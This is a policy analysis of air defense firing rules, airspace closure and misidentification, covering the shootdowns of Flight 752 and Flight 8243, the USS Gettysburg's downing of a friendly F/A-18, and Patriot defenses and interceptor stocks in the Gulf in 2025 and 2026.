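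The public record does not include the Pantsir's firing mode. The missiles that exploded near the aircraft could have been fired on an operator's mistaken order or automatically at a drone. If the system fired automatically, requiring human authorization might have helped, but only if the operator could see civil radar data or ask a controller. Limits on height and speed would have helped less here than with the Tor, because an airliner coming in to land is low and slow, and so looks more like a drone than an airliner at cruising height does.

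| | Flight 752 | Flight 8243 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Not named, but an operator launched each missile | Not public |
| Who approved the shot | The operator alone | Not public |
| Restriction in force | Outside approval for each shot, and military clearance for each take-off | Airspace closure at an unclear time; orders to the crew not public |
| What would probably have saved the aircraft | Closing the airport, a release lock, or civil flight data at the launcher | Closing the airspace before the aircraft came within range |

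### Who may close airspace, and why governments keep it open

Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, each state is responsible for the safety of flights in its own airspace. Its civil aviation authority normally closes or restricts airspace by issuing a NOTAM, a short official notice to pilots and airlines. Other governments can issue flight bans or advice only to the airlines they regulate, and an airline or captain can always decline to fly.

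The officers who control the missiles may have no power over civilian flights. Hajizadeh said his units had asked Tehran to ground all flights, without success, but the Canadian team found no evidence of this. It thought Iran's Supreme Council for National Security, where military and civilian leaders meet, probably had the final say on grounding flights.

Iran restricted traffic in the west of the country. Its military rated the danger of misidentification as very high for flights crossing the Iraqi border and high on four nearby airways, and controllers stopped using those airways at about 5:15 a.m., three hours after the missile attack. The military rated the danger low for departures from Tehran and added only the requirement that it clear each flight before the engines started. The military cleared Flight 752 at 5:55 and shot it down 20 minutes later. Iran did not warn airlines about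 the capital's airspace.

Even a small chance of being shot down can be far too high for an airliner. Airlines have roughly one fatal accident in several million flights. A one-in-100,000 chance of being shot down on leaving Tehran that morning would have been dozens of times the ordinary risk of flying.

Iranian officials and their critics have suggested several reasons why Iran kept its airspace open during the crisis. The first head of Iran's investigation said in a recorded call that closing the airspace over Tehran could have warned the United States of the coming attack. That might explain why the airport was open before 2 a.m., but not why it was still open at 6. Others have suggested that Iran feared an outflow of money, or wanted airliners overhead to deter an American strike. The Canadian team could not establish the first and found no evidence for the second. Iranian officials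 also pointed to their record of managing air traffic safely through the eight-year war with Iraq. Iran's foreign minister called the decision partly technical and partly political.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) offers guidance on closing airspace but does not make the decision. Its definition of a conflict zone includes airspace where forces are "in a heightened state of military alert or tension" that might endanger aircraft. By that definition, Tehran was a conflict zone before anyone fired at it. Under ICAO's guidance, a state should assess the threat and tell airlines what it is and how to respond, early enough for them to plan routes around it. After Russian-backed forces shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Dutch investigators noted that no clear international rule specifies when a state must close its airspace. Safer Skies, a strategy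 that Canada proposed in response to such losses, calls for common practices among states for sharing information and issuing warnings and restrictions, and for better risk assessment by airlines. It leaves the decision to close airspace to the state, which may be about to fight.

Warnings from other governments partly fill this gap. At 3:40 a.m., two and a half hours before Flight 752 took off, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American airlines from Iran's airspace because of the "potential for miscalculation or misidentification." Ukraine was not on the agency's distribution list, and Ukrainian officials said they never received the notice. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first bulletin on Iran nine days after the shootdown.

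In January 2020, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rated the risk over Iran as high below 25,000 feet, a height that short-range launchers such as the Tor cannot reach. After American and Israeli forces struck Iran on 28 February 2026 and Iran retaliated, EASA issued a warning that covered Tehran's airspace at all altitudes (*Airspace of Iran*). The broader warning makes sense near an airport, since every flight must pass through the lower air to take off or land. But it applies only to European airlines and to foreign airlines on flights to, from or within the European Union, so it would not cover a Ukrainian airliner flying from Tehran to Kyiv.

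### Restricting the traffic or the weapon

Closing airspace lets air defense crews keep their automatic modes and fast reactions, and leaves them fewer harmless tracks to sort. If Iran had closed Tehran's airport from 2 a.m. until Flight 752's actual departure time, it would have delayed nine departures and diverted 15 arrivals. But Hajizadeh said the danger of war had been exceptional for more than a week. Closing a capital's main airport for that long would strand many thousands of people and disrupt trade, and few governments would do it each time tension rose.

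Limits on the weapon suit long crises better than airspace closures do because flights can continue. They also protect aircraft that a closure misses, such as military transports or an airliner whose pilots have not heard the notice. However, they leave the defense less time to respond, and they depend on a frightened launcher crew obeying them. A government could combine the two by closing the airspace near a launcher whenever the launcher goes to its highest alert, and lowering the alert before reopening the airport.

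Closing the airspace would put flights already on approach in greater danger, because missile crews would expect no airliners and find any remaining track more suspicious. Controllers should therefore land or divert the aircraft within range before the launchers go to full readiness. A sudden drone attack may not leave time for this, which is a reason to require human authorization until controllers confirm that the sky is clear.

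### Separating airliners from targets

If the airport stays open, the launcher's crew needs to know which tracks are airliners. Iran's investigators wrote that a joint civil-military center in Tehran had Flight 752's details and civil radar data, but nothing they published shows that this information reached the Tor. A data link showing the flight's name beside its track would probably have prevented the shot. It would also have exposed the misalignment, because the civil radar tracks would not have matched the launcher's own.

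Such a link can fail in the same way as the operator's call for approval. A receiver at the launcher would not depend on headquarters, because it would pick up the identity and position that airliners continually broadcast. Flight 752 was broadcasting both, according to OPSGROUP, a network that shares information on flight risks. The broadcasts can be wrong. A tracking website showed another airliner leaving Tehran that morning making impossible right-angle turns, probably because of a faulty transponder or software. Jamming of satellite navigation, as reported near Grozny, can also corrupt the position that an aircraft sends. Civil radar measures position independently, so a launcher with both sources can check one against the other.

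No-fire corridors are cheaper. The Canadian team's experts said that some countries with older launchers mark civil air lanes by hand on the radar display and check them with the command post. Crews may not fire inside a marked lane, or may fire only with approval.

A corridor drawn on a misaligned display protects the wrong piece of sky. An aircraft at distance r from a launcher that is misaligned by an angle θ appears displaced by

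2 × r × sin(θ/2).

At 10 km, a bearing error of 105 degrees shifts an aircraft's apparent position by 16 km, well outside a typical lane, while an error of 5 degrees shifts it by 0.9 km, which a sensible margin would cover. Marked lanes could still have helped the Tor's crew, because successive airliners would have appeared outside their lanes and someone might have asked why.

The third method, a transponder check, works only if the launcher can query civil aircraft. Placing a launcher that could not do so beside an international airport, without another source of identification, was a planning error regardless of what the operator did later.

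All these measures face the same objection as a corridor rule for the Vincennes, that an enemy can fly down an air lane or send a civil code. For example, a lane 10 km wide that crosses the edge of a launcher's 12-km range would cover about an eighth of the horizon as seen from the launcher. An attacker who knows this would come through the lane, so a total ban on firing into it would give him a free path.

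The objection is strong against a corridor that grants complete immunity, but much weaker against one where the crew needs human authorization to fire. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters per second takes 48 seconds to cover 12 km. A 15-second approval leaves 33 seconds, enough for at least one shot if the crew is ready and the approver is at the launcher. Approval from a distant center might take too long, as it did near Tehran.

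Imitating an airliner is also harder when the defender checks an aircraft's flight history as well as its transponder code. Civil radar had followed Flight 752 since it left the runway in Tehran two minutes earlier, a track that a missile fired from Iraq could not have had. To pass that check, an attacker would have to copy a flight that controllers expect, at the right time and place, without the real flight appearing beside it. Inbound flights are easier to imitate because a missile could join an arrival route from abroad, but controllers can talk to the pilot and ask for a turn. A small drone launched near the airport defeats most of these checks, because it gives the defender little history to examine. Closing the airspace answers the objection most completely, because it leaves no airliners for an attacker to hide among.

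## Aegis ships in the Red Sea, 2023 to 2025

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, began firing at merchant ships in the Red Sea and at the warships protecting them. Unlike the Tor crew near Tehran, which fired on a night when no attack came, the US Navy's crews in the Red Sea faced real weapons for months. By December 2024 the Houthis had tried to hit Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a chart from a Navy investigation cited in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). More than 30 of the Navy's surface warships fought in the campaign, and the Houthis are not known to have hit any of them.

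The Houthis fired drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles. Waiting for human authorization adds the least risk against the drones, because a propeller-driven drone flying at 50 meters per second covers less than a kilometer during a 15-second approval. A captain has time to approve every shot against a few drones, but much less time against ballistic missiles.

Navy officials have said little in public about automatic modes. The captain of USS Carney said that his crew had 9 to 20 seconds to respond to ballistic missiles, including the time to check that nobody was on deck. That check suggests that people on his ship ordered the shots, or at least cleared the system to take them. No public count exists of how often ships in the Red Sea used Auto-Special, the Aegis mode that launches missiles by itself.

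In an early mistake, a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper drone in February 2024, according to Business Insider. No human check stopped the launch, and the missiles never reached the drone because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

### USS Gravely

On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx gun to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away, US officials told CNN. They said ships in the area had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. The public record does not explain why the Gravely's longer-range weapons failed to stop this one.

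It also omits the gun's mode and whether anyone ordered the gun to fire. The timing suggests automatic mode, because a missile covers the last mile in about six seconds. Someone already waiting at the console might fire in that time, but few captains would want to depend on it. If the gun had been set to hold fire, as the working Phalanx on the Vincennes was in 1988, the missile would probably have hit.

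Because Phalanx has such a short range, its automatic mode mainly endangers the ship's own helicopters and friendly jets passing close by. A crisis rule could therefore leave it in automatic mode and require the crew to hold fire only while friendly aircraft are within range.

### The night of 21 December 2024

Eleven months later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18F Super Hornets from the aircraft carrier it was defending, USS Harry S. Truman, and destroyed one of them. The Navy released its 152-page command investigation in December 2025. It was the most heavily censored of four reports on the carrier's deployment, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

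The cruiser Gettysburg rejoined the Truman on 18 December. It ran air and missile defense for the whole strike group, meaning the carrier, its escorts and its aircraft. The Truman launched its first strikes on the Houthis at about 5 p.m. UTC on 21 December, after about a week in the Red Sea. Link 16, the data network connecting the ships and jets, failed at about 6 p.m. and came back just after 9.

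The Houthis struck back sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones amid reports of more drones in the air, a US official said in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group. The change surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object.

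Commanders then ordered the defending jets back to the carrier, just as the cruiser became less able to recognize them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information center, and that the crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar because a helicopter was landing. The ship's IFF system malfunctioned, and so did the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's early warning plane. The returning jets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown". Some radio messages had gone unanswered, and people aboard believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed, so they took the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

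At 11:25 p.m. UTC on 21 December, early on 22 December local time, the Gettysburg fired a Standard Missile at the first Super Hornet, which had been refueling other aircraft. The jet's two crew members saw the launch and assumed the ship was shooting at a drone. When the missile turned toward them, they ejected, and it struck the jet moments later. Rescuers pulled both from the water.

The cruiser fired at the second jet 92 seconds after the first shot, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred by preventable* (2025). The second jet's crew had seen the first jet explode. The pilot lit his afterburners and held off ejecting when he saw the missile's motor burn out, and the missile passed about 100 feet away. The cruiser had also targeted a third friendly aircraft, but someone aboard shouted "abort" before it fired.

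### Who approved the shots

The Aegis mode in use that night is not in the public record, but investigators treated the decision to engage as the captain's and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". They wrote that he had little awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. If Aegis had fired by itself, they would have had to explain how he had set it up, and nothing in the published findings suggests that they did. Most likely, a person ordered each shot, and the shout came in time for the third aircraft because the crew had not yet fired at it.

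The rules of engagement and the weapons control status are not public. Even a strict weapons tight order might not have saved the jet, because the crew had decided that the tracks were cruise missiles, which they could have shot under any status. The Vincennes crew had made the same kind of mistake when it labeled an airliner an F-14.

### What contradicted the label

The jets were approaching a carrier that had just recalled its aircraft, so a friendly aircraft should have been the first explanation for an unknown track. The Washington Times (2025) reported that investigators found "multiple data points" indicating the jets were friendly, although the new watch did not know that the ship's IFF had failed.

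At 11:25, almost as the mistake happened, the strike group's legal officer noticed "blue tracks", meaning friendly ones, where the display had shown a hostile missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Word of a "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for a possible friendly fire incident, spread through the group. But the battle watch captain, the staff officer on duty, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reported. The cruiser fired its second missile well within that time. Investigators concluded that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped it, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025).

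The equipment had been giving poor information for weeks. Watchstanders described IFF replies that were out of date, encrypted Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and replies that the system failed to match with tracks from other ships, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16 should have given the crew a second way to recognize the jets, because aircraft on the network automatically send their position and identity to every other unit. Investigators listed a fault in these messages among the ship's deficiencies. The network's three-hour outage does not explain the mistake, because the network had been back for more than two hours when the cruiser fired.

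The Aviationist also reports that no mechanical failure contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with the IFF fault it describes. "Mechanical failure" may refer only to the missiles or the jets.

An IFF failure is more dangerous when the crew doesn't know about it, because they will take the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy instead of giving it little weight. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working and, according to Breaking Defense, faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. This is a form of automation bias, though in this case the crew put too much trust in the absence of a signal.

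The new watch could have tested the system by querying an aircraft it knew to be friendly, such as the ship's own helicopter, and checking for a reply. This might have exposed the fault, but the failures were intermittent, so the system might have passed the test and still failed to identify the jets.

### Training, fatigue and silence

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three causes: too little training together, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the strike group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and stepping in if necessary, when someone is making a mistake.

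The Gettysburg operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Navy had planned a ten-day exercise for the whole group before the deployment but cut it to two days because it was short of refueling ships on the East Coast. The cruiser's officers took no part in planning the strikes of 21 December. Its watch team did not understand when the strikes would take place, how the aircraft would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. The air wing had prepared an air defense briefing, but the air defense commander had not fully approved it and not every unit received it.

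Some watchstanders had been on duty for more than nine hours. Investigators thought physical and psychological strain might have made it harder for the crew to understand what was happening. It is harder to show that fatigue was a cause than that the crew was tired, however. The new watch had only just taken over, and its main problem was that nobody had told it about the IFF fault.

According to Task & Purpose, the investigators also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to challenge the decision. This weakens the defense that the attack left no time to think. However, the crew had to work out which tracks were jets while watching for more missiles, whereas an investigator reading a log afterward already knows. The finding is strongest for the second shot, because the radio call and the blue tracks were available by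 then.

The shout of "abort" is the one clear case of forceful backup that night. No public account describes what the person who shouted it saw. If a colleague's shout could stop the third engagement, one could probably have stopped the second.

### What the Navy changed

Navy officials told reporters that they had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis. They had found that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, so other crews in the Red Sea had also been relying on a flawed check. They also described 15 new training initiatives. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group.

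The Navy replaced Hodges in January 2025. Press accounts say it "relieved" him, a word the Navy uses for both dismissals and routine handovers. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog commentary written before the report came out, says he was not dismissed. The published version of the report omits the names of those the Navy disciplined.

The Navy's announced changes are meant to give crews better data and more practice. As publicly described, none of them limits when a ship may fire.

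### Whether a restriction would have stopped the shots

Limiting only automatic fire would probably have made no difference, because a person ordered the shots. To help, a restriction would have had to bind the captain as well. The figures in the table assume a real cruise missile flying at 300 meters per second and use the timings from the earlier worked example.

| Restriction | Effect on the Gettysburg's shots | Delay against a real missile |
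|---|---|---|
| A return corridor in which each target needs a second check | Probably prevents both, if the crew knows the plan | None outside the corridor, about 15 seconds inside |
| A second check for any target above 500 feet | Probably prevents both, but the jets' heights are not public | None for a sea-skimming missile, about 15 seconds for a higher one |
| Confirmation from the carrier | Might prevent the first, very likely prevents the second | About 30 seconds |
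| An automatic pause after any report of friendly fire | Prevents only the second | None until someone makes the report |

The strike group already had a plan for how its aircraft should return, but the cruiser's watch team did not understand it. A return corridor would have failed for the same reason unless it appeared on the Aegis display, where a crew that had missed the briefing would still see it. The corridor is also riskier than an airliner's route because it leads to the carrier, the ship an enemy most wants to hit. A corridor 10 km wide covers about 23 degrees of the horizon at 25 km, where a sea-skimming missile first appears. Planners can put it on the side away from Yemen so that few missiles would come down it, but the jets would then fly further and burn more fuel, after a night on which they already needed tankers.

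A single 15-second check inside the corridor would have little downside, because in the worked example one delay that long before the first shot does not reduce the number of shots.

The height limit would work well for most of an approach to a carrier. An aircraft descending toward the deck at the usual angle of about 3.5 degrees stays above 500 feet until it is roughly 2.5 km away. Below that height it would look more like a missile, though its speed would normally distinguish it. The second pilot's escape shows how a speed check could fail, because a jet that lights its afterburners speeds up and so looks more like a missile. The extra check would also help a cruise missile that flies high and dives at the end.

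Confirmation from another ship is useful only if its crew has different information. In 1988 the admiral in Bahrain approved the Vincennes's shot based on the cruiser's own mistaken report. On the night of the Gettysburg's mistake, the strike group's staff also seems to have accepted that the target was a missile until about the time of the first shot. The carrier's air traffic controllers would have been better to ask, since their job was to bring the jets in and they could talk to the pilots. But they might have been slow to answer, and the carrier and cruiser had given pilots conflicting information that night.

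Such a question and answer would take about 30 seconds by radio, though that figure is a guess. In the worked example, a ship that waits 30 seconds before its first shot gets three shots instead of four, and the chance that the missile hits rises from 0.8 to 2.7 percent. The faster missile in that example would arrive before the answer. But the Gettysburg fired its two shots 92 seconds apart, about three times as long as it would have needed, by that guess, to ask the carrier about the second jet and get an answer.

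The Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026), an Indian research institute, compares the shootdown with the loss of the RAF Tornado in 2003, which a deliberate pause might also have prevented. But the Gettysburg's captain had better reason to fire quickly, because his group had just shot down two real cruise missiles, while nobody in the Tornado case was expecting an anti-radiation missile.

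The case is difficult for anyone writing crisis rules because the break-even calculation used for the Stark would have favored firing. When the aircraft at risk is a two-seat fighter, the threshold is only about a 5 percent chance that the track is hostile, and after the attack that evening almost any captain would have put the chance higher. To prevent the shot, a rule requiring more certainty would have had to set a threshold far above the one that balances the lives at risk. A rule requiring the captain to check again before firing is easier to defend, because the check takes seconds and might show that the track is friendly.

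Many crisis rules also loosen once the enemy attacks, because crews then have a right of self-defense. That night, the rules would already have loosened shortly before friendly aircraft came home, when those aircraft were in the most danger. Business Insider reported apparent confusion about whether the attack had ended. A commander could set looser rules to expire, for instance 20 minutes after the last confirmed weapon, unless someone renews them. But the ships might then be in the slower setting when the next wave of missiles arrived, with time for fewer shots.

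## Patriot in the Gulf, 2025 and 2026

Patriot crews in the Persian Gulf have faced far larger attacks than the Gettysburg's crew did. On 23 June 2025 Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. From 28 February 2026 it attacked the Gulf Arab states with thousands of missiles and drones. Attacks on this scale are the best argument for keeping an automatic mode. But defenders also began to run out of interceptors, which gave them a reason to restrict that mode that has little to do with airliners.

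### The defense of Al Udeid

Iran was retaliating for American strikes on its nuclear sites the day before. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the defense in his *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025). That morning, American commanders received warnings of an attack, and most people left the base. Two Patriot batteries stayed, with about 44 American soldiers. Toward sunset their headquarters ordered them to point the batteries north, and the missiles came at about 7:30 p.m.

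Caine said the officer in control was the tactical director, a first lieutenant aged 25 or 26. He called the lieutenant "the sole person responsible to defend this base." Since the Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017, commanders had probably either changed that arrangement by 2025 or delegated the authority before the attack. Caine did not say which. His speech was a tribute to the soldiers, so it may exaggerate how much the lieutenant decided alone.

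Before the attack, the soldiers at the launchers turned a key that gave the lieutenant's vehicle control of the missiles. This removed a physical barrier to firing, much as turning the Fire Inhibit Switch key does on an Aegis ship. The Pentagon has not made public which mode the system was in, and it cannot be inferred from the key turn. Caine said the soldiers had "only seconds to make complex decisions", which suggests they were approving shots, but they would also have had decisions to make in automatic mode, such as whether to stop an engagement.

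The crew expected to have about two minutes, enough for one person to approve eight shots at the 15 seconds each used in the earlier worked example. Iran fired more than eight missiles, though the counts differ. President Trump wrote that defenders intercepted 13 and "set free" a fourteenth because it posed no threat (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Iran Launches Missile Attack at Al Udeid*). Qatar counted seven missiles and then 12 more, one of which landed inside the base (Binnie, *Qatari, US air defences defeat Iranian ballistic missile attack*). If the lieutenant approved every American shot, he or she must have worked faster than 15 seconds each, approved several together, or left many of the missiles to the Qatari Patriot crews, who were also firing.

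Caine called it the largest single Patriot engagement in American history but kept the number of interceptors fired secret. In Altman's *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (2025), David Shank, a retired colonel who once ran the Army's air defense school, estimated two to four per incoming missile. That would be 28 to 56 interceptors for 14 missiles, or 38 to 76 for 19.

PBS News (2025) reported that on 11 July, after the Associated Press published an analysis of satellite images, the Pentagon acknowledged that one missile had hit a dome at the base that housed secure communications equipment. If this was the missile that Trump said the defenders had set free, they misjudged where it would land. Crews often let a missile fall on empty ground to save interceptors, but when the target is an air base surrounded by desert, a small error in the predicted impact point can mean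 that a missile expected to land in the desert hits the base.

The long warning made human control much easier. Commanders could decide hours ahead who would fire and at what, so a single approval for the whole raid would have taken almost no time. Automatic fire would also have been unusually safe that evening, because most aircraft had left the base days before, as Altman noted, and the crew was expecting ballistic missiles from a known direction.

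### Iran's attacks in 2026

War began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated mainly against Gulf states, several of which host American forces. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, compiled official reports and other public data on the first week in *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026). It counted 1,206 drones and missiles on 1 March, then between 190 and 392 a day until 8 March. Drones made up about 71 percent of the total, but missiles made up about 68 percent of the weapons fired at Qatar.

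The table combines these figures with regional totals and official counts from the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The UAE counts come from reports in Military Times (2026), Emarat Al Youm's *الدفاعات الجوية الإماراتية تتعامل مع 16 صاروخاً باليستياً و42 طائرةً مسيّرة اليوم* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Armed Forces honoured* (2026). The regional totals come from Bloomberg Government's *Sustained Iran Missile Attacks Add Pressure on US to Defend Gulf* (2026).

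| Date in 2026 | Area and period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Gulf states, one day | 867 drones and 339 missiles recorded |
| 4 March | UAE, since the war began | 941 drones detected, 876 intercepted |
| 8 March | UAE, since 1 March | 1,422 drones and 246 missiles detected |
| 29 March | UAE, since the war began | 1,914 drones, 414 ballistic and 15 cruise missiles "dealt with" |
| 30 March | Gulf states, since the war began | About 4,000 drones and almost 1,200 ballistic missiles launched |
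| 9 November | UAE, dates not given | 2,875 drones, 705 ballistic and 37 cruise missiles intercepted |

Only the figures for 4 March allow a direct calculation of the share that got through. The UAE failed to intercept 65 of the 941 drones it detected, or 7 percent, though some of the 65 may have crashed in the sea or the desert. The figure covers the whole defense, including fighter aircraft, so it is not Patriot's failure rate.

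The later totals are harder to use. In September a presidential adviser said that Iran had launched 3,300 missiles and drones at the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Iran launched 3,300 missiles, drones at UAE; most targeted civilian sites* (2026). Two months later the government claimed 3,617 interceptions. Interceptions cannot exceed launches, so the two figures must cover different periods or use different methods.

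Only a general judgment is available on interception rates for ballistic missiles. Park describes them as high but not perfect in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, a July CSIS analysis, and notes that the attacks that got through caused casualties and extensive damage to bases.

Patriot had more trouble with slow drones. According to *To Fight Iran's Drones, U.S. Taps Ukraine's Hard-Earned Knowledge*, American officials said that its batteries had occasionally let them through, and that at least six of the American troops killed early in the war died in drone attacks. Shank explained in TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages* (2026) that a small drone reflects little of a radar's signal, and that a radar not looking for an object of that size and speed will miss it. Changing the fire mode does not help against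 such a drone, because even in automatic mode the system can fire only at what its radar has found.

### From the ceasefire to December

A ceasefire interrupted the war, but fighting had resumed by July, and Iran was launching fewer weapons than before. In early October the United States sent more Patriots to protect energy sites in Saudi Arabia and Qatar while it prepared for major new combat operations, according to Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*.

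The attacks reported in November were much smaller than those of March. On 13 November, US Central Command said its forces had shot down two drones headed for Bahrain. It denied Iran's claim to have hit a radar there, according to The Vanguard USA's *CENTCOM* (2026). Five days later, Iran's army claimed to have struck Patriots at Ali Al Salem in Kuwait, the base to which the RAF Tornado was returning in 2003. Kuwait said it was engaging drones and reported no damage, according to Shafaq News' *Iran targets US Patriot systems, launch sites in Kuwait* (2026).

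An attack on 21 November did more damage. VietNamNet's *Iran phá hủy radar Patriot tại Bahrain* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 3 December in which two American officials said that an Iranian drone had destroyed the radar of an American Patriot battery in Bahrain. A Pentagon spokesman declined to confirm the details. A battery has only one radar, so its launchers are useless until the Army replaces the radar or connects them to another unit's.

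Iran had been attacking warning sensors since the start of the war. By late March it appeared to have destroyed the radar of a longer-range American defense system in Jordan and damaged a large early warning radar in Qatar, according to TWZ. Losses like these make it riskier to wait for human authorization as a war goes on. The lieutenant at Al Udeid had hours of warning and about two minutes to act, and a crew that has lost its early warning may have much less time.

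### Running out of interceptors

*Iranian attacks have nearly depleted air defence missile stocks in Gulf states* (Diakonov, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Gulf states had fewer than 2,800 of the two main types of Patriot interceptor before the war, and that missile defense doctrine called for firing two at each target. Bloomberg Government reported that at least 2,400 had been used by 30 March. That is exactly twice the 1,200 ballistic missiles in the same report, so the figure may be an estimate based on doctrine instead of a count of launches. If so, it excludes interceptors fired at drones, and the true total was probably higher.

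The United States had its own stock, which CSIS estimated several times.

| Date in 2026 | CSIS estimate for American Patriot interceptors |
|---|---|
| Before the war | 2,330 in stock |
| Late April | Almost half used |
| Late May | More than 1,000 used, against 172 delivered in fiscal year 2026 |
| Late July | 759 to 827 left |

The April figure comes from Fortune (2026), the May figures from Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), and the prewar and July figures from Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Air Defense Focus Shifts* (2026). Army leaders would not confirm the estimates. If CSIS is right, the interceptors left in late July would have covered about 380 to 410 more targets at two per target. The UAE alone had dealt with 414 ballistic missiles in the first month. In May, CSIS expected the United States to need until 2029 to rebuild its stocks even if the war did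 not resume.

The Gulf states told Washington they were so short of interceptors that they had to choose which incoming weapons to engage, according to a CBS report cited in Middle East Eye's *Interceptor shortage could force Gulf states to be selective in their targets* (2026). Park warned that the United States and its partners might have to take more risks with interceptions, because nothing else in the region could do the same job against ballistic missiles. The Navy's ships were generally too far away.

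### What is known of the mode

The modes that American and Gulf crews used in 2026 are not public. The closest description of American practice comes from Shank, who was asked how investigators would examine a failed interception. He spoke of a "human in the loop", a decision maker who directs a lower unit to engage a specific target. This suggests that a person ordered each engagement, possibly from outside the battery. But Shank had retired and was explaining the chain of command in general. Crews might still have used automatic mode against a large ballistic missile raid, as the Army had instructed crews to do by 2002.

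According to Kyiv Post, which relays a report in The Times, Ukrainian Patriot crews control engagements by hand and typically fire one or two interceptors at a target. Against newer Russian ballistic missiles, which follow complex paths to hide where they are going, operators often turn off automatic targeting and wait until the last possible moment to fire. This is good evidence that manual control can work against some ballistic missiles, but weaker evidence that it works as well as automatic fire, because the account comes largely from Ukrainian officers and does not compare interception rates in the two modes.

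### How mode, envelope and missiles per target affect consumption

The number of interceptors a battery uses is the number of targets it engages multiplied by the average number of interceptors it fires at each. The engagement envelope and the crew's decisions determine how many targets it engages. The average per target depends mostly on the firing rule, which sets how many interceptors the battery fires at a target and whether it waits to see the result before firing again.

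The firing rule can matter more than the mode. Suppose 1,200 ballistic missiles arrive and each interceptor independently has a 0.7 chance of success, as in the earlier worked example.

| Interceptors fired at each missile | Interceptors used | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,200 | 360 |
| One, then a second if the first misses | 1,560 | 108 |
| Two together | 2,400 | 108 |
| Four together | 4,800 | 10 |
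| Eight together | 9,600 | Fewer than 1 |

Firing four interceptors together instead of two stops 98 more missiles and uses 2,400 more interceptors, or about 24 for each extra missile stopped. Going from four to eight uses about 500 more interceptors for each extra missile stopped. Waiting to see the first result before firing again uses 840 fewer interceptors than firing pairs and lets no more missiles through. At the 2026 delivery rate, 840 interceptors is almost five years of American supply.

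Waiting takes time, however, so requiring human authorization for each shot can lead crews to fire in pairs at ballistic missiles and use more interceptors, as in the earlier worked example. A single approval for the whole raid avoids this.

Requiring human authorization can save interceptors against drones. If Patriot had fired two interceptors at one in ten of the 4,000 drones launched by the end of March, it would have used 800, a third of the number needed to fire two at every ballistic missile. An automatic system engages every drone that meets its conditions, while an operator can leave some to fighters or guns, or let them crash in the desert. Drones are slow enough that the delay rarely matters. Authorization saves interceptors only if the operator sometimes declines to fire, because an operator who approves every engagement the computer recommends uses as many as the automatic mode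 does.

Limiting the envelope for automatic fire could achieve the same saving without asking anyone. If a battery allowed automatic fire only at tracks faster than 500 meters per second, it would still engage ballistic missiles at once, while drones and cruise missiles would need a person's approval. The limit would also exclude airliners, and fighters except near their top speeds. Like any limit by type of target, it would not have saved the F/A-18 in 2003. It also works poorly for cruise missiles, so a battery that expects them would need a separate rule.

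Scarcity is a stronger argument than price for saving Patriot interceptors, because an interceptor used on a drone is not available for the next ballistic missile, which nothing else nearby may be able to stop. The price gap is large. A Shahed, the main Iranian attack drone, costs about $20,000 to $50,000, according to OPB's *Cheap drones are reshaping modern warfare* (2026), while Shank put the newest Patriot interceptor at $3 million to $5 million. Two interceptors at $4 million each cost 160 to 400 times as much as the drone. But it is better to compare their price with that of the drone's target. A Patriot radar can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so firing two interceptors at a drone about to hit one costs far less than losing the radar.

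Patriot crews in the Gulf may have fired as many as eight interceptors at a single target, but this cannot have been normal. A Ukrainian officer told The Times that he was astonished by reports of such firing, according to Kyiv Post. At eight per target, the Gulf states' entire prewar stock would have covered 350 targets, and Iran had fired almost 1,200 ballistic missiles at them by the end of March.

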